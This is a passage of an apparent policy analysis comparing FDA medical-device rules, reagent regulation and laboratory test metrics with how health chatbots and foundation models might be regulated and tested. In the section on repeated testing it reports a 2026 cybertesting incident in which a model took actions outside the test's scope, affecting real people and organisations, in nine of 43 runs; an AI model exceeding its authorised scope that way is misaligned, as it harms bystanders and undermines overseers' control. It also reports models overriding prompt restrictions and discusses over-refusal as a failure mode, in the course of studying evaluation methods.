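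The Petrie-Flom Center's *Health AI Chatbots are Legally Medical Devices* (2026) argues that this shouldn't settle the matter. The FDA can consider a product's design and the maker's knowledge of how people use it, and OpenAI acknowledges that users routinely ask its original chatbot about their health. The article, written by a student fellow and a law student, also treats a lack of guardrails against diagnosis as a design choice that shows intent. It doesn't test which guardrails the product has, so that part of the argument holds only if they are missing. The argument from health records is stronger, because inviting people to upload test results is a design choice that is difficult to explain without some medical purpose. An ordinary chatbot offers much less evidence of that kind.

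So far the disclaimers have worked. MedTech Dive reported in September 2026 that commercial chatbots do not currently fall under the FDA's purview. But *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 review, reports that the public increasingly relies on general-purpose models for health decisions, even though the models' terms warn against this use.

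### The 2026 guidance on decision support

Software for doctors can escape device law in another way. In 2016 Congress excluded some software that helps health professionals make decisions, and FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) gives the agency's current interpretation. Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the document, sets out four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

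- It does not analyse medical images or signals, such as the trace from a heart monitor.
- It works with medical information, such as symptoms, individual test results and clinical guidelines.
- It supports a health professional's judgment without replacing or directing it.
- It lets the professional review the basis for a recommendation, so that they don't rely mainly on the software.

Software that gives one specific diagnosis or treatment fails the third condition. But in January 2026 the FDA announced that it would not enforce device requirements if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. It did not seek public comment first, according to the National Law Review. The policy can cover a program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble for a doctor to consider, but not one that predicts trouble within the next 24 hours. The FDA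 reasons that a doctor in a hurry has no time to check the basis for the prediction and is more likely to over-rely on it (automation bias).

The last condition is particularly hard for language models to meet. They can produce a fluent explanation for almost any recommendation, but it may not reflect how the model reached that recommendation. Checking the explanation against a guideline has some value, but a doctor who did so might still not know why the model ignored a detail in the patient's notes.

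The exclusion covers only software for professionals. If software gives the same kind of recommendation to patients or caregivers, the FDA considers it a device, though other policies spare some low-risk products from enforcement. Oddly, a company that openly sells a symptom checker to patients has to deal with the FDA, while a general chatbot can answer the same questions with just a disclaimer.

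### Can instructions keep a model within its claim?

Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, tested whether written instructions could stop 2024 versions of OpenAI's GPT-4 and Meta's Llama-3 from acting like medical devices. Their opening prompt told the model that it was a decision-support tool in a doctor's office, that the FDA had not authorised it, and that it must not give specific diagnoses or treatment directives, especially in an emergency.

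The researchers then asked about preventive care for an imaginary patient, followed by one of five emergencies: cardiac arrest, sepsis, a severe allergic reaction, stroke or opioid overdose. They ran each scenario five times, for 25 emergency answers per model. Both models' final answers on preventive care followed the rules, although Llama-3 sometimes started to give specific advice, then withdrew it. In the emergencies, GPT-4 gave device-like advice every time and Llama-3 did so 52% of the time. A longer prompt with 48 examples copied from FDA guidance did not change these overall rates.

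Finally, the researchers posed as an intern who didn't know what to do. GPT-4 gave device-like advice in 80% of its answers with the short prompt and 68% with the long one, while Llama-3 did so in 36% and 76%. GPT-4 had already broken the rule in every emergency without the intern's plea.

The study was small, used two models that are now old, and tested only prompts, which are probably the weakest way to restrict a model. It also used the FDA's earlier guidance, but the 2026 version probably wouldn't change the main result much, because urgent decisions still fall outside the exclusion.

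A bigger difficulty is that "device-like" advice isn't always harmful. Some of it was to call emergency services or to give naloxone, which bystanders can use to reverse an opioid overdose. A model that followed its instructions might have withheld advice that could save a life. Weissman and colleagues judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate, but in their table of examples Llama-3 recommends aspirin for an opioid overdose. Unless that entry is a misprint, the models' advice was less reliable than the paper's summary implies.

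### Conversations that change the use

Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) links the decision-support guidance to the FDA's concern about conversations that become more directive, because both the guidance and the agency's discussion paper depend partly on whether users know enough to judge an output for themselves. The law firm adds that the two frameworks do not match exactly.

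Suppose a woman asks a chatbot what a blood pressure of 150/95 means, and it tells her that this is above the normal range. She then mentions that she is 34 weeks pregnant and, in a third message, that she has a headache and sees flashing lights. These are warning signs of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy, so a good answer would now tell her to get medical help immediately. In three messages the chatbot has gone from explaining a measurement to emergency triage of a particular patient, without its developer changing the labelling. Under the 1998 guidance, adding a claim of emergency triage to a blood pressure monitor would very likely give it a new intended use.

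Crowell & Moring report that the FDA thinks open-ended inputs and changing components make a product's intended use harder to limit. Ordinary device regulation assumes that the maker defines the use before sale, but a chatbot's users determine much of its use themselves, often without realising it.

### Certifying only named uses

One response is to keep the existing method and certify a model only for uses that someone has named and tested. For example, a firm might name drafting hospital discharge letters as the use, specify the users and patients, and compare the model's drafts with letters written by doctors.

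Hospital staff may find this natural. *Participatory Assessment of Large Language Model Applications in an Academic Medical Center* (Carra, Kulynych and colleagues, 2025) describes six months of work with 30 staff and patient representatives at Lausanne University Hospital. A chatbot for clinical decisions ranked first in the initial survey. After discussing the options in detail, the group rated it the least safe of seven, and two administrative tasks, classifying incident reports and rewriting discharge documents in plain language, tied for first place. For both tasks, it is fairly clear what a good result looks like.

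But this approach would not cover general chatbots, which many patients use for medical questions. It would also discourage firms from making honest medical claims, because a firm that made one would have to pay for studies, while a rival with a similar model and a disclaimer would not. Suzanne Levy Friedman, a lawyer at Honigman, told MedTech Dive that most generative AI tools on the market are already "dancing around the FDA-regulated space".

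Naming a use doesn't always make it narrow, either. Carra and colleagues ask how anyone could fully assess the risks of a clinical chatbot when users could ask it a potentially infinite range of questions. *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* finds a similar conflict between EU device law, which expects a provider to define and estimate a product's risks, and models that keep their general capabilities after being adapted to one medical task.

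### Regulating foreseeable use

A government could instead hold developers responsible for any use they can reasonably predict, even if they disclaim it. Luis Gil Abinader of Generation Patient, a group for young adults with chronic conditions, told MedTech Dive that he wants more oversight of chatbots, whether or not companies market them for health. Developers know that people ask chatbots about symptoms, so it seems reasonable to expect them to prepare for those questions.

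Almost every use of a general-purpose model is foreseeable, so a developer required to validate all foreseeable uses would have to prove that the model works for people of every age, with every disease, in every setting. The prevalence example shows why one study could not cover them all. A search engine or a medical encyclopaedia might face the same demand. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants the FDA not to apply its generative AI framework to tools that do not meet the statutory definition of a device.

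Treating a firm's knowledge of a use as evidence that it intended that use would also discourage developers from studying their users' health questions, since the findings could be used against them. The Washington Legal Foundation (2022), a pro-business legal group, argues that awareness of off-label demand should not by itself establish intended use. It cites FDA comments suggesting that sales and distribution data would not be enough.

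A narrower rule could treat design choices, such as a health brand or a feature for uploading medical records, as evidence of intended use, but not a developer's knowledge that people use the product for medical questions. This rule would cover ChatGPT Health but not every chatbot, and 21 CFR 801.4 arguably allows it already. It would not help people who ask the same medical questions in the ordinary version of ChatGPT.

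### Restricting the model to its claim

If a product can't do anything outside its claim, the claim becomes accurate again. The FDA's discussion paper proposes testing for this. According to Innolitics, testers would try to push a medical AI product outside its scope using adversarial prompts, emotional manipulation and long conversations. The product would also fail if it refused too many legitimate requests.

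Developers have stronger tools than the prompts that failed in the Weissman study. They can use a separate program to screen answers, or let the model choose only from responses that clinicians have written. The strictest restrictions can work well, but they do so by removing most of what makes the model general-purpose.

Better engineering may not fix a looser restriction, because the model often has to make a medical judgment to recognise that a question is medical. Suppose a traveller asks an airline's chatbot how to relieve a sore, swollen calf after a long flight. The cause could be cramp, or a blood clot that might travel to the lungs. If the chatbot suggests stretching, it may miss an emergency. If it refuses to discuss health, the traveller gets no warning. If it tells the traveller to seek urgent care, it is directing action on a serious condition, which would place it well up the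 FDA's risk matrix.

Weissman and colleagues raise the possibility of a new kind of authorisation, not tied to specific uses, for "generalized" decision support. They also mention approving the firm instead of each device, much as CLIA certifies laboratories. That would avoid listing every use, but they acknowledge that its guarantees of safety and effectiveness would be uncertain, and that nobody yet knows how best to assess a system with such a broad purpose.

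## Ingredients sold without a diagnostic claim: reagents and foundation models

The FDA has long overseen some products with no particular final purpose, including the chemicals laboratories use to build their own tests. A company that sells an antibody may not know whether a laboratory will use it to diagnose leukaemia or to study mice. In 1997 the agency limited what such companies could claim and who could buy from them, while the laboratory had to show that the finished test worked. Foundation models reach medical products in a similar way, because developers supply them to other firms, which decide what to build.

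### Buffers, antibodies and research products

The simplest ingredients are general purpose reagents (21 CFR 864.4010), which have ordinary laboratory uses and aren't labeled for a particular diagnosis. Examples include fixatives that preserve tissue, salt solutions, and Taq polymerase, an enzyme that copies DNA. They are class I devices, and makers can sell them without FDA review. A salt solution can ruin a test if it is bad, but it doesn't determine what the test detects.

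An analyte specific reagent (ASR) is the ingredient in a test that recognises the analyte, the substance the test looks for. CustomsMobile's *Analyte specific reagents*, a copy of 21 CFR 864.4020, lists antibodies, receptor proteins and nucleic acid sequences as examples. Each must be intended to identify and measure an individual substance in a biological specimen.

The FDA put most ASRs in class I and exempted them from premarket review. It reserved stricter classes for ingredients of tests with wider public health consequences, such as tests for HIV or tuberculosis and tests that screen donated blood. The agency could give even an ingredient a risk class based on its use because an antibody against one virus can only go into a few kinds of test.

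Products labelled for research use only are subject to much lighter rules. Their makers must label them as not for use in diagnostic procedures, but don't have to follow the manufacturing rules that apply to ASRs. In principle, no patient's care depends on these products.

### How responsibility passed to the laboratory

Suppose a company sells an antibody that binds to CD20, a protein on the surface of certain white blood cells. Laboratories use such antibodies to help identify the type of leukaemia or lymphoma a patient has.

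The company must make the antibody under the FDA's manufacturing rules. Under 21 CFR 809.10(e), the label must identify the antibody and give its source, concentration and purity. The company may not advertise how well the antibody detects disease, because 21 CFR 809.30 (eCFR, *Restrictions on the sale, distribution and use of analyte specific reagents*) bans any statement about analytical or clinical performance in the advertising. For a class I reagent, the advertising must instead state that "analytical and performance characteristics are not established".

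The rule also restricts sales of the antibody to manufacturers of diagnostic products, laboratories qualified for high complexity testing, and organisations that don't diagnose patients, such as forensic laboratories. A doctor's office with a certificate for only the simplest tests can't buy it.

The laboratory then designs the test, deciding how much antibody to add to a blood sample, which instrument to use, and how brightly a cell must glow to count as positive. Under CLIA, it must establish the test's accuracy, precision, sensitivity, specificity and range before reporting patients' results. It must state on each report that it developed the test and determined its performance, and that the FDA has not cleared or approved it. Only physicians and others authorised by state law may order the test.

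The laboratory is responsible for everything except the antibody, and nobody has had to show the FDA how well the finished test works. The restrictions on labelling and advertising don't apply if the company sells the antibody to a manufacturer of test kits, presumably because the FDA can regulate the kit itself.

This division of work made sense for a single antibody, because the seller knew what was in the bottle and the laboratory had the staff and samples to check whether its test measured correctly. The arrangement was weaker on clinical validity, which CLIA does not require a laboratory to show.

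### Roche's AmpliChip

In 2003 Roche planned to sell a much more complicated product as an ASR. Its AmpliChip CYP450 was a chip that used thousands of short DNA probes to detect variants of two genes that affect how people process many common drugs. Codeine, for example, relieves pain mainly after the enzyme encoded by one of these genes, CYP2D6, turns it into morphine. People without a working enzyme get little relief, while people with an unusually active one can get a dangerous dose of morphine.

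If the chip had been an ASR, Roche could have sold it without FDA review, and each laboratory would have had to establish the chip's performance. The FDA decided that the chip was not an ASR and that Roche needed authorisation. Roche applied, and the FDA authorised the chip in December 2004.

The FDA had good reason to refuse. The laboratory would have been responsible for the test, even though Roche had made most of the decisions that determined whether it worked, including choosing the probes and designing the method for turning thousands of signals into a result. A laboratory could have run DNA samples with known variants through the chip, but some variants are so rare that most laboratories would have struggled to find enough samples to check them all.

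The FDA clarified what counted as an ASR in guidance issued in 2007. A single antibody or a matched pair of DNA primers could qualify, but an array of probes could not. A reagent also did not qualify if the seller bundled it with others or promoted it with software for interpreting the results.

### The 2013 guidance on research-only products

Laboratories also used research-only products to test patients. From 2011, for example, American laboratories offered pregnant women blood tests for Down syndrome that ran on Illumina DNA sequencers labelled for research. Many customers no longer used such products only for research, and their suppliers often knew this.

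In draft guidance that year, the FDA said makers should stop selling research-only products to laboratories they knew were using them for diagnosis. Laboratories objected that they had no authorised alternative for some tests, including some for rare diseases. The FDA dropped this demand from the final guidance in November 2013 and said it would look at all the circumstances of a sale. Encouraging laboratories to validate a product and offer it as a clinical test could show that the maker intended it for diagnosis, even if the product was labelled for research only.

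The compromise avoided cutting off useful tests, but it unintentionally gave suppliers a legal reason not to help laboratories validate products for patients, even though the supplier often knows the product best. A supplier that helped could face more legal risk than one that sold the same product and gave no help, though patients would probably be worse off without that help.

AI developers could face a similar problem. In 2025, Google released MedGemma, a family of downloadable models for developers of health software. In the documentation, Google tells developers to adapt and validate the models for their own use, and warns that outputs are not meant to directly inform diagnosis or treatment. The warning is reasonable. Google also publishes the models' results on medical tests, which helps developers choose between the models. If regulators treated those results as proof of a diagnostic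 purpose, Google would have a reason to publish less.

### A foundation model as an ingredient

The table compares an antibody sold as an ASR with a foundation model that other firms use to build medical products.

| | Antibody | Hosted model | Downloadable model |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the seller knows | Its identity, source and purity | How it trained the model and how the model did on tests | The same, but less about how people use it |
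| What the buyer can test | The finished test, on known samples | The finished product, on a small share of possible inputs | The same, and the model's inner workings |
| Who can fix a fault | The seller replaces a bad batch, or the laboratory changes its method | The developer changes the model, or the buyer adds checks around it | The buyer retrains its own copy |

A model's developer knows less about its product than the table might suggest. The FDA noted in 2024 that the datasets behind generative AI are often so large that developers typically can't know everything in them. An antibody supplier can measure impurities and print the result on the label, but no comparable measurement exists for a model. A developer may learn about a serious weakness only when a customer finds it.

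Testing is also harder for the buyer. A laboratory can check its CD20 test with samples that contain many, few or no cells carrying the protein. Generative AI devices may have too many possible inputs and outputs for testing on a representative sample to be practical, according to an FDA passage quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026). The developer's policies may also affect the product. Hall Render points out that the underlying model can influence when a device refuses to answer. If a developer made its model more cautious about overdoses, a poisons advice tool built on it might stop answering doctors' questions.

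Suppose a hosted model sometimes reads micrograms as milligrams, a thousandfold error, and 200 firms have built medical products on it. One firm finds the fault and adds a program that checks every dose. This protects its own patients, but the other 199 firms may never hear about the problem, and only the developer can correct the model for all of them. An antibody supplier with a bad batch can trace it by lot number and tell the laboratories that bought it. The model's developer could act faster than the supplier, but only if someone reported the fault and the developer decided to fix it.

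### Where the comparison breaks down

An antibody has a fixed composition and a narrow function. A general-purpose model is as versatile as a salt solution, but it can also supply the diagnosis. The FDA could regulate salt solutions lightly because they didn't determine the result, and most antibodies lightly because a qualified laboratory did the rest of the work. Neither reason applies when a firm adds a page of instructions to a model and the model then produces a diagnosis from a patient's notes.

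In that respect the model resembles the AmpliChip, since the supplier has done most of the work before the buyer receives it. But Roche designed its chip to read two genes for medical purposes, so the FDA could review it for that use. The AmpliChip decision is a better precedent for a model trained to read chest X-rays and sold as a "component" than for a model that also writes software and poetry.

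Another difference is that the public can use many foundation models directly. An antibody is useless to a patient without a laboratory, so the FDA can protect patients by restricting who buys it. A developer could restrict medical use of its hosted model to qualified firms, which might improve their products but wouldn't protect someone who asked the same model about a lump through an ordinary chatbot. If the model's weights were downloadable, the developer couldn't enforce the restriction.

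The developer of a hosted model can change it remotely, even after a customer has finished validating a product built on it, whereas a reagent supplier can't alter a bottle already in a laboratory's refrigerator.

### The FDA's proposed master file

The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper suggests a way for a developer to tell the agency about its model without becoming a device maker. The developer would voluntarily submit a confidential Foundation Model Device Master File. In an interview with MedTech Dive, Morrison Foerster lawyer Brigid Bondoc compared the proposal to the FDA's arrangement for gel capsules. A capsule manufacturer may not want to reveal its ingredients to drug companies, but the FDA needs to know them when it assesses a drug sold in the capsule.

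The idea builds on an existing programme for device components and materials. Innolitics reports that the FDA had already suggested using that programme for a foundation model in 2024, when the firm asked the agency for advice on a product. Covington's *Could FDA Model Master Files Facilitate Use of Third-Party AI Models* (2025) considered a similar approach for drug companies that rely on another firm's AI.

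Hall Render gives the fullest list of what a developer might submit:

- the model's architecture and the origin of its training data
- the uses it supports, its known limitations and the ways it fails
- its results on health benchmarks, including results for different groups of patients
- its safeguards, and whether logs of its activity are available for audit
- commitments about updates

A device maker could refer to the file in its own application if the developer gave permission. FDA reviewers would then read the relevant information while assessing that device, but the device maker would not necessarily see it. If 50 firms built devices on the same model, the developer could describe the model once, and reviewers could use that description for every device.

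Filing would not authorise the model for any medical use. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that each device maker would still have to demonstrate independently that its product was safe and effective. This follows from the FDA's view that evaluation should cover the finished device in its intended configuration, "and not the foundation model standing alone". For example, a file might show that a model does well on questions about drug interactions, but it couldn't show that a particular hospital tool retrieves the right patient's medication list before querying the model.

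The arrangement could still cause problems for the device maker. If a developer's file showed frequent errors in children's drug doses, an FDA reviewer could ask the device maker for more testing on children but might not be able to explain why. Not having seen the file, the device maker could also leave out extra checks the product needed. A laboratory that buys an antibody can learn most of what it needs by testing it, so the supplier's secrets matter less.

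Developers may also decide not to file. In its paper, the FDA acknowledges that they have "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make a voluntary file useful. Innolitics thinks disclosure could help a developer stand out to medical customers. I find this plausible for developers that compete for health care business, but medical devices may be a very small part of a large developer's sales. The FDA could give developers a stronger reason to file by asking for more testing when a device relies on an undocumented model, since device makers would then have a reason to choose documented ones.

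### What commenters wanted

Many of the comments on the paper were about who should be responsible for generative AI medical devices. Health care providers' groups wanted technology companies to answer for the devices' safety and performance, arguing that a tool's makers are best equipped to evaluate it (Vaidya, 2026, *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*). ATA Action, the lobbying arm of the American Telemedicine Association, also called for manufacturers to be accountable (Pennic, 2026, *ATA Action Responds to FDA on Generative AI Medical Devices*).

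The providers' argument is persuasive when applied to doctors, because a doctor can't investigate why a model made an error. How it applies when one company makes the model and another makes the device is less clear. The model's developer is better placed to find a fault in the training data, while the device maker is better placed to find out whether its product misreads discharge notes. Under the master file proposal, the device maker would be responsible for both.

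The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wanted the FDA to evaluate the specific tasks a device performs, such as gathering information from a patient or recognising when to escalate care. It opposed claims of general "competency". This approach fits the FDA's focus on finished devices, but testing each device separately could miss a weakness that many products share unless someone compares the results.

Device makers can try to fill some of the gaps by contract. Hall Render advises them to review their rights to audit the model and to receive notice of updates. The advice is sensible, but a small company may have little power to negotiate with a large AI developer.

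### What the EU requires developers to tell their customers

Since August 2025, Article 53 of the European Union's AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to give documentation directly to the firms that build on their models, and to keep it up to date. Developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market. The documentation must give these firms a good understanding of what the model can and can't do, and help them meet their own legal duties. Developers can still protect trade secrets.

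Annex XII of the Act lists the minimum contents, including the tasks the model is intended for, its acceptable use policy, its architecture and number of parameters, the types and maximum size of its inputs and outputs, and the technical means of integrating it into a product. Where applicable, the developer must also describe the type and origin of the training data and how it curated that data. Developers that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice also agree to answer firms' reasonable requests for further information, normally within 14 days.

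The EU duty is closer to the label on a reagent, because the developer must give the buyer the information. But the FDA's list would be more useful to a medical reviewer. Annex XII doesn't specifically require medical benchmark results, failure rates in different groups of patients or commitments about future updates. A firm building a dosing tool might learn that the model "can make mistakes in calculations" without learning that it makes far more of them for children.

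Combining the two arrangements would probably work better than using either alone. Developers could tell device makers about known medical weaknesses and give the regulator commercially sensitive details, such as the model's architecture, in a confidential file. Disclosing a dosing error would rarely reveal a developer's technology, though the developer may have other commercial reasons to keep the error secret.

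The EU duty also exempts many open-source models, unless they pose systemic risk. To qualify, a developer must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use, but doesn't have to supply the full documentation in Annex XII. A firm that builds a medical product on an exempt model can therefore examine it more closely than a hosted one, but may have to find for itself faults that the developer already knows about.

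## Technical testing: does the instrument do the same thing every time?

A firm that buys an antibody or a model has to test it to find its faults, and so does a regulator. FDA's *Technical Performance Assessment of Digital Pathology Whole Slide Imaging Devices* (2016) describes how makers can test a scanner for faults before any pathologist uses it to make a diagnosis. It is guidance, so makers may use other methods if they can justify them. Most of the tests need only optical equipment and slides with known properties, not patients.

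### From the slide to the screen

Under the guidance, a component is any hardware or software that changes the image between the glass slide and the pathologist's eye. The program that joins strips of the image therefore gets the same attention as the lens. The table shows the main optical and digital components, with an example of a fault in each.

| Component | What the maker measures or reports | Possible fault |
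|---|---|---|
| Light source | The colours in the light that reaches the slide, and how much its brightness varies during a scan, a working day and the lamp's life | A stain looks paler in the afternoon |
| Optics | Distortion, colour fringes and evenness of light across the image | Cells near the edge look stretched |
| Sensor | Its response to light, and its electronic noise | Specks appear in dark areas |
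| Stitching | Focus and coverage on calibration slides, such as printed grids | Part of a gland disappears at a join |
| Compression | The method, how much it shrinks the file and whether it discards detail | Fine texture in a nucleus blurs |
| Display | Brightness, colour, sharpness, dead pixels and stability with age | Faint staining fades into the background |

Every component could pass its test and the system could still perform poorly. The lamp might be slightly yellow and the display slightly warm, each within its limit, but together they could make a pale stain hard to see. The FDA therefore recommends testing the whole system when component tests are "unable to capture the interplay between components".

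Each of these system tests compares the scanner with an imaginary perfect scanner given the same slide. To test colour, for example, engineers make a slide with patches of known colour, ideally similar to stained tissue. They measure each patch with a separate instrument, scan the slide, measure the colours on the display and calculate the difference. To test stitching, they can photograph the area around a join in a single shot and compare that picture with the stitched one. To test tissue coverage, they calculate the percentage of the tissue that appears in the image. If a slide holds 200 square millimetres of tissue and the image shows 196, coverage is 98%, but the missing 4 square millimetres could be a separate fragment containing the tumour.

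Focus was harder to test because tissue is uneven and the technology for making suitable test slides was still under development in 2016. The FDA let manufacturers use real tissue instead, as long as they included extra slides with uneven surfaces.

Philips also had to show that pathologists saw the same things each time. According to Innolitics' copy of the decision summary, researchers chose 21 features that pathologists look for, such as dividing cells, and selected 399 small areas of tissue that contained them. In one study, they scanned each slide three times on the same machine, letting the machine cool for at least six hours between scans. Three pathologists then recorded which features they saw in each scan, with at least two weeks between readings.

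Each pathologist's answers about a feature matched in 92.0% of comparisons, and in 93.8% when the three scans came from different machines. For both studies, Philips had required the lower end of the 95% confidence interval to be at least 85%. Pathologists at three different sites, each with their own machine, agreed 90.2% of the time. Using a different machine did not reduce agreement, so most of the inconsistency probably came from the pathologists.

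### Why the authorisation named a monitor

The Philips authorisation specifies one display model, the PS27QHDCR. FDA's review of a Roche system specifies an ASUS PA248QV, a monitor anyone can buy. The evidence came from the whole path from slide to screen, which people in the field call the "pixel pathway", so it didn't show what would happen with another screen. *Tissue Multiplex Analyte Detection in Anatomic Pathology* traces the FDA's definition of a whole slide imaging system to the agency's long talks with industry and pathologists.

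The approach was logical but inconvenient for laboratories. Xiong and Sirintrapun (2026), in *Display performance and standards for primary digital pathology sign-out*, explain that a laboratory that substitutes another display has modified the authorised system and must validate the result itself. Manufacturers regularly discontinue monitors, so replacing a broken screen could require this work. Medical-grade monitors also cost more than professional ones, although the few studies that compare them have found little difference in diagnostic accuracy. The evidence has gaps where screen quality probably matters most. One study found complete agreement between microscope and screen on HER2, a breast cancer marker, but left out the cases with the faintest staining.

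Closed file formats caused a similar problem, because laboratories could view Philips images only in Philips's software. *Prioritizing cases from a multi-institutional cohort for a dataset of pathologist annotations* describes how FDA researchers and their collaborators needed images from an FDA-cleared scanner but did not have one, so they paid Ohio State University to scan their slides on a Leica Aperio machine. They chose that machine because non-proprietary software could open its files.

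Philips had to file a new 510(k) to change the display panel in its own system, according to an FDA record, but the change required only technical tests. FDA records also show a separate clearance for a Barco display, although Xiong and Sirintrapun write that the FDA does not clear monitors as stand-alone devices. That clearance covers the display only when it is used with scanners validated with it.

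The FDA has since allowed more mixing of scanners, viewers and displays, one listed combination at a time. Its review of CaloPix, an image viewer, lists the scanners and displays with which the maker validated it. The makers of some newer viewers have relied on direct comparisons of pixels. Innolitics reports that PathPresenter's viewer had only bench tests and no clinical study. PathPresenter compared 180 pairs of images and found that 95% of colour differences were below 3 on a scale where 1 is barely visible. Innolitics (2025) reports that PathAI's viewer came with a plan, authorised in advance, for adding scanners and displays. Proscia's *Keeping digital pathology open*, a viewer maker's own account, describes a tool that measures how differently two viewers render the same file.

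Mixing components became easier because engineers could measure what passed from one to the next. A firm that wants to replace the foundation model inside a medical product has no equivalent test. Two image viewers should produce nearly identical pixels from the same file, but two models can give equally good answers in different words. A word-by-word comparison would flag hundreds of harmless differences and give no special weight to a changed dose.

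### Five measures of a laboratory test

The FDA's form for diagnostic products has headings for the measurand, which is the quantity a test measures, and for properties such as the detection limit. The agency marked these "not applicable" for Philips's scanner because it produces a picture. They apply to tests that produce a number. *Laboratory-developed tests and in vitro diagnostics* notes that CLIA rules cover such measures too. An imaginary PSA test illustrates five of them. Its threshold is 3 nanograms per millilitre, the level at which the European screening trial offered men a biopsy.

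**Accuracy** is how close results are to the true value. If a reference sample contains 3.0 nanograms and the test reports 3.3 on average, the test reads 10% too high. A man with a true level of 2.8 would then get a result of about 3.1 and be referred unnecessarily.

**Precision** is how close repeated results are to each other. Suppose one test reads the 3.0 sample as 2.9, 3.0, 3.1, 3.0 and 3.0, and another reads it as 2.4, 3.6, 3.0, 2.7 and 3.3. Both average 3.0, so both are accurate on average. The standard deviation, a measure of spread, is about 2% of the average for the first test and 16% for the second. With the second test, a man near the threshold might be referred or reassured depending on which day he was tested.

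**Limit of detection** is the smallest amount a test can reliably distinguish from none. Blank samples don't always read zero. If their readings average 0.02 with a standard deviation of 0.02, about 95% of them will be below 0.02 + 1.645 × 0.02, or roughly 0.05. The limit of detection is the amount of PSA at which a sample will read above that level 95% of the time. If readings of samples with little PSA have a standard deviation of 0.03, the limit is about 0.05 + 1.645 × 0.03, or 0.1. The limit matters after surgeons remove a prostate, because PSA should fall almost to zero and a rise may mean the cancer has returned. This test could not reliably detect a rise from 0.02 to 0.05.

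**Interfering substances** change the result without changing the amount of PSA. Some tests use biotin, a vitamin, to attach their antibodies to a surface, so high-dose supplements can distort the reading. A laboratory can check for this by splitting a sample and adding biotin to one half. If the plain half measures 4.0 and the other measures 2.8, the supplement could hide a result that should have led to a biopsy.

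**Reportable range** is the span of values over which the laboratory has shown that results are reliable. If the range runs from 0.1 to 100, the laboratory shouldn't report a reading of 400 directly. It can dilute the sample tenfold, get a reading of 40 and multiply by ten, provided it has checked that dilution works.

To be informative, these measures rely on four assumptions that laboratory staff rarely need to discuss: the possible inputs are limited enough to sample well, a reference value exists for comparison, the instrument's behaviour is stable, and it behaves the same way in a test as in ordinary use. All four are problematic for general-purpose models.

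### Sampling from unlimited inputs

Unlike a blood test, a general-purpose model accepts almost any text, so the results depend heavily on which prompts the testers choose.

In *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), 29 experts reviewed 445 benchmarks, which are standard sets of tasks for comparing language models, that appeared at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 17.1% used any random sampling to choose their tasks, and 12.3% relied entirely on data that was easy to get. The paper gives the example of a mathematics exam that bans calculators. The exam uses numbers that suit mental arithmetic, so a good score doesn't show that a model can handle awkward ones.

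Bean and colleagues point out that language models are also sensitive to small changes in prompts, and recommend that benchmarks include several versions of a question. Human exams rarely do this, because a student who knows the answer usually recognises the question when it is reworded. A tester might ask a model about the same overdose using the drug's brand name, its generic name and a common misspelling. If the advice changed, the fault would be a bit like a PSA result that depended on the colour of the tube's label.

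### Repeating the same test

Even an identical prompt can produce different answers, because most systems choose each word partly at random. Developers can reduce the randomness, but a model that always gives the same wrong answer is precise but inaccurate, like a PSA test that always reads 10% high.

The variation can be more serious when a model works as an agent, taking a series of actions with software tools. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) separates three kinds of consistency: whether repeated attempts all succeed or all fail, whether the agent takes similar steps, and whether the cost is similar. An agent that handles insurance claims might approve the same claim all ten times but check the policy only six times, and a tester who recorded only the decision would call it perfectly repeatable.

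A 2026 cybersecurity test shows why one run isn't enough. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, asked Claude Mythos 5, a frontier model made by Anthropic, to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that the model took actions outside the scope of the test, affecting real people and organisations, in nine of 43 runs (21%). If each run carried the same independent risk, a tester who ran the task once would have had a 79% chance of seeing nothing wrong, and one who ran it ten times would still have had about a 10% chance.

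With only 43 runs, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 35%. Statisticians have standard ways to calculate such ranges, but Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% of benchmarks used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Rare behaviour takes far more runs to detect. A tester would need about 3,000 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing something that happens once in 1,000. That many runs is practical for short answers but difficult for tasks that take an agent several hours.

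### What counts as the right answer

A scanner isn't meant to measure a specific quantity, but engineers can describe the ideal image and measure how far the real one falls short. Many of the tasks people give to general-purpose models have no ideal output to compare against. Two good doctors would write different discharge letters for the same patient, and a third letter might be better than either.

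Test designers often avoid the problem by choosing tasks with short, fixed answers. In Bean and colleagues' review, 81.3% of benchmarks used exact matching against a set answer for at least part of the score. Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks, such as writing a working database query. Exact matching makes scoring reliable, but a model that picks the right diagnosis from a list may still write a letter that leaves out the patient's allergy.

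It is also often unclear what a benchmark is supposed to measure. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that a capability such as mathematical reasoning is a construct, meaning a theoretical quantity that researchers have to infer from test scores because they cannot measure it directly as they can height. If several tests measure the same construct, their scores should rise and fall together across models (convergent validity) and be less closely related to scores on tests of other things (discriminant validity). If scores on a mathematics benchmark tracked scores on a formatting test as closely as they tracked scores on other mathematics tests, the benchmark might mostly measure whether models can put an answer in the required format.

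Psychologists have used constructs for decades, so this does not make measurement impossible. But benchmark designers have often skipped the work of validating their tests. Bean and colleagues found that only 53.4% of articles offered any evidence that their benchmark measured what it claimed to. Most defined their subject, but 47.8% of those definitions were contested, including definitions of "harmlessness". These percentages are approximate because the experts agreed only moderately when two reviewed the same article. The review stops at 2024, and some newer benchmarks may be better.

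A regulator could not certify a model as "harmless" on this basis the way it could accept a PSA test's accuracy. The test's maker and critics can at least send the same reference sample to a third laboratory.

### Keeping the instrument stable

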